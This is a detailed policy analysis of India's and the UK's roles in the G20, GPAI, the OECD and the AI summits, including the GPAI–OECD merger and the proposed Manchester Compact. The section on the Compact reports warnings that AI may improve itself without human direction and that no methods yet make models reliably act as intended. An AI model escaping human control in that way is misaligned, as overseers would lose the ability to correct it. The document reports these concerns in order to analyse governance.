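# India and the UK in the G20, the Global Partnership on AI and other multilateral AI forums

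## The forums, and the seats India and the UK hold in them

India and the United Kingdom discuss artificial intelligence (AI) directly with each other and in larger international forums. The main forums are the G20, a group of large economies; the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), in which governments work with outside experts; a series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023; and the United Nations. The UK also belongs to the G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), two groups of mostly rich democracies that India has not joined. The wider forums borrow text from these two groups. India held the G20 presidency in 2023 and chaired GPAI in 2024. The UK will hold the G20 presidency in 2027.

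These forums produce declarations, principles and joint projects, and none has produced an AI rule that legally binds India or the UK. For a negotiator, they differ mainly in who can block a text and whether a government that dislikes a text can stay out of it without stopping the others from agreeing to it.

### How each forum decides

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and, since 2023, the African Union. It has no founding treaty and no permanent secretariat. The presidency passes to a different member each year, and the presiding government sets the agenda, chairs the meetings and circulates the drafts. Leaders adopt their declaration by consensus. Silence counts as assent, but any member can keep a sentence out by objecting to it. Members usually resolve an objection by making the wording vague enough that no one opposes it.

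A G20 declaration is a political promise without legal force, and the G20 has no staff to check whether members keep it. A research group at the University of Toronto does some of that checking. Raina and Batra (2024), in *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report*, assessed a pledge from India's presidency to promote international cooperation on AI and further discussion of its governance. The group gave full marks to all twenty members it scored, including China, Russia and the United States. Verbal affirmation counted as action under the scoring guidelines, so the full marks are weak evidence that the pledge changed any member's behaviour.

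Like the G20, the G7 has a rotating presidency, no secretariat and a communiqué that leaders agree by consensus. Its members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the United States, and the European Union also attends. Hosts invite other governments, often including India's, to particular sessions. Guests can speak at these sessions but do not negotiate the communiqué.

The OECD is a permanent organisation in Paris with a founding convention, 38 member countries and its own staff. Its Council can adopt Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, and Recommendations, which are not legally binding but which governments are expected to do their best to follow. Its AI text is a Recommendation. Non-member countries can formally sign up to a Recommendation, which the OECD calls adherence. In an update for its 2025 ministerial meeting, the OECD (2025) attributed the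 high take-up of its standards to evidence, consensus and periodic review. This is the organisation's assessment of its own work, but it does carry out the reviews, and the G20 has no equivalent for its AI principles.

GPAI has had two sets of rules. Its *Terms of Reference* (2022) gave authority to a Council of member governments, which voted only when a member objected and then decided by a two-thirds majority. Members normally had two weeks to object to a written proposal. A Lead Chair, serving for one year, ran the Council's meetings, hosted the annual summit and took the lead in speaking for the members in public. Membership created no legal rights or obligations. The partnership was to concentrate on applying AI and putting agreed principles into practice rather than writing new high-level norms, and national defence was outside its scope.

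In July 2024 GPAI and the OECD's members combined in an integrated partnership, which kept the GPAI name. The plan that GPAI (2024) put to ministers replaced the two-thirds vote with consensus, so a single government can now block a proposal. The main working body is now a Plenary that meets twice a year. A Council of ministers gives it direction, and a Steering Group prepares proposals but does not make decisions.

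The AI summits have no members or rulebook. The host government invites the participants and leads the drafting of a declaration, and each government then chooses whether to sign it. A refusal is visible and may embarrass the host, but it does not block the declaration.

The UN General Assembly has the widest membership, with 193 states holding one vote each. It often adopts resolutions without a vote, as it did with one on AI in March 2024, but any member can ask for a vote, and a majority can then adopt the text over objections. A G20 presidency cannot use a vote to override objections. Assembly resolutions on subjects such as AI are recommendations, so they do not legally bind the states that voted against them.

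### Who sits where

The table also includes BRICS, a group of large emerging economies named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The group has since admitted other countries.

| Forum | How it decides | India | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20 | Consensus | Member; presidency in 2023 | Member; presidency in 2027 |
| GPAI | Consensus since July 2024; two-thirds vote before | Founding member; Lead Chair for 2024 | Founding member |
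| OECD | Consensus | Not a member; takes part in some work | Member |
| G7 | Consensus | Frequent guest | Member |
| BRICS | Consensus | Founding member | Not a member |
| AI summits | Each government decides whether to sign | Host in 2026 | Host in 2023 |
| UN General Assembly | Consensus or vote | Member | Member |

GPAI is the only specialised AI body in which India and the UK have had equal rank from the start. OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists both among the fifteen founders of 2020 and the 46 current member countries, which are joined by the European Union. Under the 2024 plan, members would have equal standing whether or not they belonged to the OECD.

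Even so, the UK entered the merged body with more seats than India. In mid-2024 both countries sat on GPAI's Steering Committee, but only the UK also had a place on the bureau of the OECD's Working Party on AI Governance, the committee of officials that handles the organisation's AI principles. India and the UK are on an equal footing in the partnership's own business, but the power to amend the principles stays with the OECD Council, where the UK has a seat and India does not.

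### The text they share

Most of the AI language that India and the UK have in common goes back to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It has two halves. The first sets out five values:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, with fairness and privacy among them
- transparency and explainability
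- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The second half of the Recommendation advises governments to invest in research, build up the data and infrastructure AI needs, shape rules that work across borders, prepare workers for change, and cooperate internationally. The Recommendation also defines an AI system, roughly as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

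The OECD Council adopted this text on 22 May 2019. In June, G20 leaders meeting in Osaka accepted a set of G20 AI Principles, explicitly labelled "non-binding", that repeated the five values. In one OECD document, leaders "welcomed" the principles; in another, they "endorsed" them. Raina and Batra record that digital economy ministers acknowledged the policy advice as guidance accompanying the principles. Later presidencies returned to the principles. The Riyadh summit of 2020 added a collection of national policy examples, the Rome summit of 2021 turned to small firms, and leaders reaffirmed the principles in New Delhi in 2023.

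An annex to GPAI's 2022 terms of reference reproduces both halves word for word, and all members had to commit to either the OECD Recommendation or the annex.

The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023 and much of the rest of the text in May 2024. Both copies, the G20 principles and the GPAI annex, predate those changes. The 2024 version deals with misinformation that AI amplifies. It also asks for mechanisms by which people can override, repair or shut down a system that behaves dangerously, and it names data and computing capacity where the 2019 wording referred generally to digital technologies and infrastructure. A delegate who cites "the principles" in a G20 meeting may therefore mean a different text from the one the G20 accepted.

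### Whether India has adhered to the OECD Recommendation

India appears to accept the OECD AI Principles through the G20 and GPAI without having formally adhered to them. A report to ministers (OECD, 2024) lists every non-member that had adhered by December 2023: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. India is not on the list, although it had been in GPAI for more than three years and was about to become Lead Chair.

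By June 2025 there were ten non-member adherents, according to the Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025). Saudi Arabia is one of the two added since 2023. The other may be the European Union, which takes part in OECD work without being a member, but the newspaper does not list the adherents.

GPAI's rules explain how India could still be a full member. The 2024 plan for the merger recorded that every member of GPAI and the OECD had adhered either to the Recommendation or to the principles in the GPAI annex, so any member that had not adhered to the Recommendation must have adhered to the annex principles. A government that applies to GPAI today must adhere to the Recommendation itself. If India has not done so since 2023, it is a member on terms that are no longer open to new applicants.

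India does not seem to object to OECD instruments as such. *Active with India*, an OECD brochure from the late 2010s, counted twelve that India had adhered to. Nor does India avoid the AI principles in practice. Its technology ministry hosted the February 2026 GPAI Council, whose co-chairs described the partnership's mission as "grounded in the OECD AI Principles" (GPAI, 2026). When drafting, it is safer to cite the principles to India as G20 or GPAI language and to avoid calling India an adherent to the OECD AI Principles.

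### What each government wants

India brings a development agenda to these meetings. It wants wider access to the computing power, data and skills that AI requires, and it argues that rules made by a few rich countries should take account of poorer ones. The IndiaAI Mission, a national programme that the Indian cabinet approved in March 2024, addresses the same needs at home by funding shared computing capacity, a platform for datasets and training. India also promotes digital public infrastructure, which means shared systems, such as those for identity and payments, that public and private services can build on. It made this a priority of its G20 presidency, drawing on its own national systems.

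The emphasis has lasted. In September 2026 India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, chaired a meeting of Global South countries in New York during the UN General Assembly. The Hindustan Times reported his message under the headline *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026).

The UK has focused on the risks of the most advanced models and on testing them. At home it chose light regulation. A March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, left existing regulators to apply a short set of principles in their own sectors and proposed no new AI statute at first. Later that year the government founded the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, which examines powerful models before their release.

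That institute gives the UK much of its standing abroad. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026), noted that it was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026. The commentary also credited it with convening the more than 100 experts behind the International AI Safety Report, which has an advisory panel with members nominated by over thirty governments. Published the week Andy Burnham became prime minister, the commentary describes the institute as an asset his government inherited from Conservative and Labour predecessors.

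The safety and development agendas overlap more than the usual contrast between them suggests. Cavanaugh and Singer worry mainly that a handful of American and Chinese companies control advanced AI, and that nobody knows on what terms Britain will be able to use it. India's complaint about access starts from the same concentration of control. Cavanaugh and Singer want Britain to trade on its testing expertise and specialised firms, whereas India asks for resources to reach more countries. The OECD text covers both agendas, with a principle on safety and advice on infrastructure and developing countries. This makes it easy to reaffirm, but a joint reaffirmation does not show which agenda a government would fund.

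### Timeline, 2019 to 2027

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2019 | OECD Recommendation on AI |
| June 2019 | G20 AI Principles, Osaka |
| June 2020 | Launch of GPAI |
| 22 November 2022 | Revised GPAI terms of reference, Tokyo |
| September 2023 | G20 summit, New Delhi |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park |
| December 2023 | GPAI summit, New Delhi |
| 21 March 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution on AI |
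| 3 May 2024 | Revised OECD Recommendation |
| May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit |
| 3–4 July 2024 | GPAI meeting, New Delhi; integrated partnership with the OECD |
| December 2024 | GPAI Council, Belgrade |
| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit and GPAI Council, New Delhi |
| 2027 | UK presidency of the G20 |
| November 2027 | G20 summit, Manchester |

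## Agreeing AI language in the G20, from New Delhi to Manchester

A G20 presidency gets AI text agreed in roughly four steps. First, the presiding government picks the year's themes. Second, ministers and the leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, draft text on those themes. Third, the sherpas revise the text until no member objects. Fourth, later presidencies decide whether to reuse it. India went through these steps in 2023, and the UK was at the first step at the end of 2026.

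### How India handled its digital text

India's main digital theme for the G20 was digital public infrastructure, not AI. Digital economy ministers met in Bengaluru in August 2023, and leaders adopted the New Delhi declaration on 9 September, the first day of their summit. The declaration (G20, 2023) covers AI last in its technology chapter, after digital public infrastructure, online security, crypto-assets, central bank digital currencies and digital services for farming, health and culture.

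Leaders "welcomed" two of India's three proposals in that chapter, a voluntary framework for digital public infrastructure and a plan for an online repository of such systems. They only "took note" of the third, the One Future Alliance, through which India wanted to offer poorer countries training, technical help and funding. In G20 drafting, taking note of a proposal means acknowledging it without supporting it. The text does not explain the weaker wording, though cost is a plausible reason.

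Negotiators also had to find wording for issues on which members disagreed. Leaders recognised the importance of "data free flow with trust", a phrase that Japan had promoted during its 2019 presidency. India had stayed out of the data initiative that Japan launched under that label. The New Delhi text adds the words "while respecting applicable legal frameworks", so a government can accept the phrase and keep its own limits on sending data abroad. Negotiators found no such wording to settle their differences over the war in Ukraine, and leaders recorded that there were "different views and assessments". The AI paragraph records no disagreement, but this is weak evidence of enthusiasm because silence counts as assent in the G20.

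### The AI paragraph, clause by clause

The paragraph opens with AI's potential to bring prosperity. Leaders then commit to using AI for the public good in a "responsible, inclusive and human-centric manner", while protecting people's rights and safety.

Leaders then agreed that eleven concerns "must be addressed", without saying whether governments, companies or others should address them. Human rights, privacy, data protection, fairness and biases relate to protecting people. Safety, human oversight, accountability, and transparency and explainability relate to how AI systems are built and run. The other two are ethics and regulation. Listing "regulation" as a concern is ambiguous, so governments that want more AI rules and those that think existing rules are a burden can both accept it.

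The sentence after the list contains the main promise. Leaders undertake to cooperate across borders on AI, and the sentence ends with the words "further discussions on international governance for AI". They name no forum, date or end product. The wording is also ambiguous, because "further" could be an adjective, meaning that members promised to help bring about more talks, or a verb, meaning that they promised to move the talks forward. Raina and Batra, who later scored the promise for the University of Toronto's G20 Research Group, read it as a verb.

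Three narrower commitments follow:

- Leaders reaffirmed the G20 AI Principles of 2019 and said they would "endeavour" to share information on using AI in the digital economy.
- They would pursue a "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach".
- They would promote responsible AI for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030.

The second commitment has the most policy content, and it leans towards adoption. It is to an approach that "maximizes the benefits" of AI and "takes into account the risks", which sets a lower standard for risks than for benefits. The term "regulatory/governance" is also broad enough to cover different policies. In September 2023 the European Union was negotiating a binding AI law, while India and the UK had none, and all three could describe their policies as regulation or as governance.

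British influence on the clause remains unproven. The UK's white paper of March 2023 also had "pro-innovation" in its title, but governments that favour light regulation use the word widely and the declaration does not attribute any phrase to a member, so the shared word is not evidence that British officials supplied it. An attributed draft or a negotiator's account could show British influence.

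### Checking whether members kept the promise

The G20 Research Group scored members only on the sentence about cooperation and governance talks. A member got +1 if it acted both to promote international cooperation on AI and to advance discussion of international governance, 0 if it did only the first, and −1 if it did neither. Every member got +1 in the final report, which covers 11 September 2023 to 10 October 2024.

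Raina and Batra credited India and the UK with these actions, among others:

| Setting | India | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Joined the consensus on two General Assembly resolutions, March and July 2024 | Joined the consensus on the same two resolutions |
| AI summits | Signed the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement | Co-hosted the Seoul summit and signed its three texts |
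| Two-country dealings | Leaders' talks or statements with France, the United Arab Emirates and Bhutan | AI safety partnership with the United States; innovation dialogue with Australia |
| Other groups | Prime Minister Narendra Modi's address to GPAI, December 2023 | G7 statements; the Council of Europe's convention on AI |
| Development aid | None listed | Strategy to support digital services and AI rules in poorer countries |
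| G20 | Joined labour and digital ministers' declarations, 2024 | Joined the same two declarations |

The UK's column contains more commitments that a government could fail to deliver. The UK's development strategy set targets for 2030, including digital training for at least 50 million women, and the Council of Europe's convention is a treaty meant to bind the countries that join it. India's column consists mostly of meetings and joint texts. The two governments still have the same score, because a government gets the top score for doing something of each kind and no extra credit for doing more.

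Every member passed the test, so the results cannot rank them, and the group did not estimate what members would have done without the promise. At least six of the eleven actions in India's entry also appear in the UK's. Two of those six are declarations by G20 ministers, so the group counted further G20 declarations as evidence that members had kept a G20 promise.

The interim scores at first seem to distinguish more between members. The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024), which covered the period to 19 May 2024, gave Argentina and Mexico 0 and the other eighteen members, including India and the UK, +1. The average was 0.90, or 95% on a scale where −1 is 0% and +1 is 100%. The report credited Argentina with joining the General Assembly's March resolution but found no strong action on governance talks.

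The final report raises Argentina to full marks. It credits the country with joining, on 2 May 2024, a group of countries that support the G7's AI code, and with helping to adopt the Council of Europe's convention on 17 May. Both actions fall within the interim period, but Argentina's interim entry mentions neither. The higher score therefore partly reflects a fuller record of the same months, and does not show that Argentina changed course.

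A more useful check is whether the wording specifies who has to act, what an outsider would see if they did, the deadline, and what would count as failure. The New Delhi promise specifies only who has to act, and only as "we". Anyone drafting a successor can add the other three, but each addition gives some member a reason to object.

### Rio, Johannesburg and the three-country statement

Under Brazil's 2024 presidency, G20 labour ministers meeting in July were more specific about AI than the leaders had been in 2023. Raina and Batra record that the ministers said they would establish guidelines on AI and automation at work, focused on preventing algorithmic discrimination. The guidelines were to follow both the G20 AI Principles and the recommendation on AI ethics by UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. Digital economy ministers met in Maceió in September and again promised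 to promote AI's benefits, govern its risks and keep talking.

In Rio de Janeiro that November, leaders repeated the New Delhi promise on governance talks almost word for word. They added that the talks needed to include the voices of developing countries, and they gave the UN a role in AI cooperation. With these additions, Brazil's presidency moved India's wording further towards the development agenda.

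At the same summit, India, Brazil and South Africa issued a separate communiqué on digital public infrastructure, AI and data for governance. The three were then the G20 troika of previous, current and next presidencies. The communiqué's title mentions endorsement by several other G20 members, guest countries and international organisations, but does not name them. It is unconfirmed whether the UK was among them. A negotiator would need to check the list of endorsers for the UK before quoting the communiqué to British officials as agreed language.

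South Africa set up a task force on AI, data governance and innovation for its 2025 presidency, and the Johannesburg declaration included an initiative on AI for Africa. The United States boycotted that summit and objected to any declaration that implied its consent. The other leaders issued one anyway, although Argentina also declined to endorse it. South Africa treated broad agreement among those present as enough, so the United States made no commitment to anything in the text.

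### The Manchester Compact

In September 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Politico report that Prime Minister Andy Burnham would use the presidency to seek a global AI agreement, with Britain as an "honest broker". On 30 November, Burnham named the plan and gave some details to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister.

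In the official account, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham warned that AI systems might soon improve themselves with little or no human direction, which he called a "dangerous tipping point". He wants G20 members to agree a Manchester Compact with four guardrails, under the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The table compares each guardrail with the closest wording in the New Delhi text and lists the details that would make it possible to check.

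| Guardrail in the Manchester Compact | Closest New Delhi wording | What a checkable version needs |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | "Safety"; "appropriate human oversight" | A level of control that developers must demonstrate, and a consequence if they cannot |
| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | "Transparency and explainability" | Who reports, to whom and how fast |
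| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | "Accountability" | Who appoints the experts and what access they get |
| AI serves the public, including science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors | AI "for the public good" | Named uses or named restrictions |

The second guardrail would be the easiest to turn into a rule. The same announcement includes a cyber security bill that could serve as a model. The bill would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

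The first guardrail is much harder, as the government's own AI Security Institute explained in a letter to Burnham on 29 November, which he asked it to publish. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, and Nate Burnikell, its research director, wrote the letter (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). They told Burnham that there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend, and that they had found "no reliable evidence" that current techniques can keep more capable systems safe. Companies are already using AI to build AI. According to the letter, OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding equity.

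If the institute is right, no developer can fully meet the first guardrail today. G20 members could treat it as a research goal, which would be easy to sign and change little. They could also treat it as a condition for building or releasing stronger models, which would mean holding some models back. Burnham's announcement is compatible with either reading. If the talks get that far, I expect the sherpas to spend much of 2027 on that choice.

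The UK plans to fill in some of the detail through technical standards. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposals for discussion before the G20 summit in Miami, which the United States is hosting in mid-December 2026. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

### What India has been asked, and what it has answered

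Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, took the plan to Delhi on 3 December. Webindia123's *UK, India focusing on semiconductor, AI security partnerships* (2026) reports his interview with the Indian news agency ANI at the Global Technology Summit. Narayan wants G20 members to set technical standards that enforce the guardrails, drawing on lessons from India's presidency. He argued that the UK and India could "lead the way" in shaping a wider understanding of those standards. He also saw Burnham's position on human control as matching the Indian government's policy.

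ANI's account does not specify the lessons, but the New Delhi text suggests that standards that "enforce" anything are likely to meet more resistance than a framework members are free to ignore. In that text, leaders welcomed India's voluntary framework but only noted the proposal that came with funding.

The claim of alignment is Narayan's, and the interview includes no Indian reply. Modi's remarks at the G7 summit in June, five months before Burnham proposed the Compact, give the claim some support. According to Prokerala's *PM Modi calls for human-centric AI and Global Cooperation at G7 Summit* (2026), Modi argued that people must stay at the centre of AI however advanced it becomes, and cited Pope Leo XIV's call for meaningful human control. But Modi's list of AI principles includes national sovereignty, which could make India wary of outside experts inspecting Indian systems.

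Foreign minister Jaishankar spoke at the same Delhi summit as Narayan. Hindustan Times' *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships* (2026) reports his view that AI will make national capabilities and trusted partners crucial. That view would let India work with Britain without committing to the Compact, on which India's official position is still unclear.

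India's most likely request is for AI's benefits to be shared more fairly. G20 leaders promised in New Delhi to "equitably share" them, and Jaishankar was still pressing the point in September 2026. The Compact's four guardrails call for developers to be safe, open and subject to checks, but none gives poorer countries more computing power, data or training. Access to the AI Security Institute's expertise would meet a small part of that demand.

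### The case for the plan, and the obstacles

The UK has a respected testing body, and for a year it will control the G20's agenda and drafts. Unlike the G7, the G20 includes China. Other governments may also be receptive. *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?*, published by the London think tank Chatham House in October 2026, argues that middle powers increasingly see a need to cooperate and that the UK should help them do so.

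Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (December 2026) supports using the presidency to seek guardrails against losing control of AI, but argues that the UK needs the support of the United States and China. There are two reasons to agree. Under consensus, either country can block a sentence. American and Chinese companies also build most of the strongest models, so a text without those two governments would not cover most of the developers it is about.

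Their assent will be hard to get. In a March paper on the deadlock in AI governance, Chatham House (2026) argued that both countries put national advantage ahead of cooperation, and that the economics and politics of AI make coordination "close to impossible" for now. It advised governments to prepare for an AI-driven crisis and plan how to use it to reach agreement afterwards. Burnham is seeking agreement before any such crisis. His warning about a tipping point may create some of the urgency, but governments can dispute it more easily than a crisis that has already happened.

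The American presidency adds a more immediate difficulty. Washington began its G20 year by naming the removal of regulatory burdens, energy supply and new technology as its themes. In September 2026 it hosted innovation ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, where Jitin Prasada, a junior minister for technology and commerce, led India's delegation, according to India Education Diary's *Jitin Prasada participates in the G20 Innovation Ministers’ Meeting in Chapel Hill* (2026). The Miami summit comes two weeks after Burnham's announcement, which leaves little time to win support for British standards there.

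Burnham also has problems at home. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) describes a government that wants an international deal before introducing a dedicated AI law, while MPs press for stronger domestic oversight. Waiting avoids rules that other countries might not match, but it also means British negotiators will be asking other governments to accept guardrails that Parliament has not yet put into law.

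*«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a report on the Greek news site Enikos that relays Politico, adds pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable to the obstacles. Its headline calls the plan a "coalition of the willing". Taken literally, that would be an agreement that only interested governments sign. It could contain firmer commitments than a consensus text, and India could join without waiting for Washington or Beijing. But it would include the governments that control the leading developers only if they chose to sign.

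## Running GPAI and moving it into the OECD

Unlike the G20, where each presidency supplies its own staff, GPAI depended on a permanent secretariat. The OECD housed it in Paris under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023, just as India prepared to take over as Lead Chair. Members had tried and failed to negotiate a replacement. During India's year as chair, they instead merged GPAI with the OECD's own AI work, which kept the partnership running but placed it inside an organisation to which India does not belong.

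### The New Delhi summit of December 2023

India hosted GPAI's summit from 12 to 14 December 2023, while Japan still chaired the partnership. In GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), ministers thanked Japan as "the 2023 Lead Chair" and named India as "Incoming Support Chair". Some coverage got this wrong. Jain (2023), in *GPAI adopts New Delhi declaration on artificial intelligence*, wrote that members had adopted the text "under India's presidency". A summary in India Education Diary's *Three-Day GPAI Summit concluded today at Bharat Mandapam!* (2023) called India "the Chair", although it also reported that Prime Minister Modi was pleased India would chair GPAI the following year. The progress that ministers praised in the declaration was therefore made during Japan's term.

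All 29 members adopted the declaration on 13 December, after a meeting of about four and a half hours. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior minister for electronics and IT, described the declaration to reporters before the text was public. The table compares his account, as given in Outlook India's *Member Nations Unanimously Adopt New Delhi Declaration in Global Partnership on AI* (2023), with the adopted wording.

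| Subject | Chandrasekhar's account | The adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| GPAI's standing | "At the front and centre of shaping the future of AI" | "A nodal initiative that plays a key role", working with the G20, G7, OECD and UN bodies |
| Rules | GPAI to lead on AI governance; members to set broad principles and guardrails within months | Members to act "within our respective jurisdictions"; no joint rules and no deadline |
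| Uses of AI | Healthcare, agriculture and many other areas | Sustainable agriculture as a new priority; nothing on healthcare |
| Poorer countries | AI's benefits, platforms and solutions for everyone, including the Global South | Support for projects on fairer access to AI resources; a focus on recruiting low and middle-income members |

On the opening day, Modi called for a global framework that would include protocols for testing and deploying "high-risk or frontier AI tools" (*PM's address at the inauguration of GPAI Summit 2023*, India's Prime Minister's Office, 2023), but the declaration contains no such protocols.

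India did get its main theme into the text. Ministers backed India's intention to promote projects on "equitable access" to computing, datasets, algorithms, software and places to test AI systems. They committed no money and set no quantities, and any sharing had to respect intellectual property and data protection law. Elsewhere they agreed that the need for equitable access "must be considered, accounted for, or addressed", which a government can satisfy just by considering it.

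Ministers also reaffirmed their dedication to GPAI's "independent and unique identity". The hosting talks had already failed, and seven months later GPAI was part of the OECD.

### Who spoke for Britain

Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI and intellectual property, represented the UK. He joined an onstage discussion with Chandrasekhar and Japan's vice minister, Hiroshi Yoshida, and attended the press briefing on the declaration.

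In his interview in ANI's *AI has many use cases but safety is key*, he repeated the usual British line that AI could bring prosperity, especially in India, but "has to be safe". He called GPAI an important part of making AI safe and suggested that its machinery needed "a little bit of adjustment". He did not say what adjustment he meant, so the remark shows that Britain wanted some reform but not that it wanted a merger.

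### From failed talks to a merger

Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024) traces GPAI's difficulties to its design. Centres in Montreal and Paris ran the expert working groups, so other members felt that Canada and France controlled the substance of the work. Founders had attracted members by suggesting that contributions would be small or voluntary, which left the budget unstable and led to frequent staff turnover. Experts expected to recommend policy, while the United States and some large European countries wanted them to produce practical tools. The commentary argues for the merger, but the weaknesses it identifies are specific and plausible.

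GPAI's concept note of June 2024 records that the 2023 talks on a new hosting agreement "did not conclude successfully", without explaining why or naming the governments that disagreed. According to the note, members then supported a six-month extension, to 30 June 2024, and a small working group to find a lasting arrangement.

The secretariat's note describes the working group as "the Chair's proposal" without naming the country. Japan held the chair when ministers welcomed the idea in December 2023, but India held it when the secretariat wrote the note. India can fairly take credit for chairing the year in which members settled the matter, but this evidence does not show that the group was India's idea.

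Eighteen members joined at first, and the group met five times between January and May 2024. By March it had narrowed the choice to two options:

- keep GPAI's existing governance and find a secretariat outside the OECD
- create a joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name

On 7 March the Executive Council, which handled GPAI's business below ministerial level, chose the joint body. The note does not give the Council's reasons, but timing and money favoured that option. An outside secretariat would have needed a host, staff and funding within four months. A joint body could use the OECD's financial rules, so members no longer needed the kind of hosting agreement that the talks had broken down over.

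When the Executive Council made the choice, it required the new body to keep GPAI's name and identity, include a wide range of countries, serve its members and keep the experts involved. On 4 June the Council approved a detailed plan, provided that the drafters clarified the role of the expert centres. One member then asked for more detail on equal footing and control of the budget.

The Executive Council cleared the final version on 26 June and gave ministers until 28 June to comment, instead of the usual two weeks. Silence counted as approval. The plan reached ministers four days before the extension expired, which left governments little time to reopen it. The partnership announced the merger at its New Delhi meeting on 3 and 4 July.

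The most useful step for anyone rescuing a similar body was linking the extension to the working group. Members gained six months and used the first two months to narrow the question to two options. The drawback was that, by the end, a minister who disliked the plan had no alternative ready.

### What India and the UK wanted from it

There is little direct evidence of either government's negotiating position. The concept note refers to "a member" or to members collectively. The request about equal footing and the budget would have suited India, but also Argentina, Brazil, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore, the other GPAI countries outside the OECD.

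Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources stated that Australia had "supported the creation of an integrated partnership" at the July meeting. The nearest equivalent for the UK is Firstpost's *US, France, Canada, UK, Korea, and others back India's bid* (2024), which relied on unnamed government insiders. In its headline, Firstpost described the plan as making GPAI "the global AI regulator", but GPAI had no regulatory power and did not gain any.

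India's public position is clearer after the event. Jitin Prasada, the junior technology minister, chaired the ministers' meeting, and the *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council* (2024), from India's Ministry of Electronics & IT, presented the consensus as proof of "India's leadership in the global AI discourse". This shows how India wanted others to see the outcome, but not which option it had preferred in March.

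### How the merged body works

In the July declaration, GPAI (2024) committed members to take part "equally, without distinction or disparities". The annexed concept note contains the working rules.

The Plenary does most of the governing. It approves the work programme, budget and publications, and decides on new members. The Council of ministers then endorses the results. Business groups, trade unions, civil society and technical bodies can speak in the Plenary but cannot take part in decisions. The smaller Steering Group meets about once a month between Plenary sessions.

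The expert community combines GPAI's experts with the OECD's network, and by 2026 it had over 500 members. Governments nominate experts, and the secretariat can invite others. Three centres, in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo, support the experts' work with money from their host governments. Each centre has a seat on the Steering Group. Neither India nor the UK has a centre, and the 2024 plan did not provide for new ones, though members could name national research institutes to take part.

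### Testing "equal footing"

Suppose that India proposes a GPAI report on sharing computing power with poorer countries, and the UK proposes one on testing advanced models. Both would go through the same stages:

1. The government raises its idea, and members decide by consensus whether to include it in the work programme.
2. The secretariat drafts an outline with the experts.
3. The Steering Group and then the Plenary comment on the outline.
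4. The secretariat writes the full report with the experts' help.
5. The Plenary approves the report by consensus, and the OECD publishes it with both logos.

India and the UK could each block the other's report, but the UK has more say over the budget. The Plenary approves GPAI's budget, which then becomes part of the overall OECD budget adopted by OECD members. The UK takes part in both decisions, while India takes part only in the Plenary's. India could pay for its project through a voluntary contribution, but an OECD member also has a say over the common fund.

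| Test | India | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly payment | Proposed fee of €20,000, down from €54,000 | Through the OECD's core budget |
| Admitting members, choosing projects, setting working methods | Can block | Can block |
| Overall OECD budget and general rules | No vote | Vote |
| Steering bodies in mid-2024 | GPAI's | GPAI's and that of the OECD's AI working party |
| Secretariat jobs | Access still being arranged in mid-2024 | Access as an OECD member |

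The annual fee fell by €34,000, or 63%, to €20,000, and the OECD now quotes the same amount to countries that want to join. At that rate, the six non-OECD countries that entered the merged body would together pay €120,000 a year. Brookings put the minimum cost of a new international body at $5 million to $7 million a year. OECD members therefore appear to pay most of the cost, which makes the merger cheap for India and gives the larger payers a reason to want control of the budget.

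Britain's additional steering seat mattered less than it seems, because the first Steering Group included the countries on both bodies and could not take decisions. But only two of its sixteen initial government members, India and Serbia, came from outside the OECD, and British officials already knew the OECD committee whose practices the new body was adopting.

The choice of chairs has been more balanced, with one OECD member and one non-member sharing the role each time. India and Slovakia were co-chairs for the rest of 2024, Serbia and Slovakia in 2025, and Singapore and Korea at the February 2026 Council. The rules do not require this balance, so a future Plenary could abandon it.

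### Whether the merger was a good bargain for India

The merger gave India benefits it would have struggled to get from an independent GPAI. The partnership kept its name and gained a settled budget and permanent staff, and India's fee fell. Decisions now require consensus, so other members can no longer outvote India as they could under the old two-thirds rule. Brookings also expected GPAI's work to feed directly into OECD policy recommendations, which would give India a way to influence texts it has no power to adopt.

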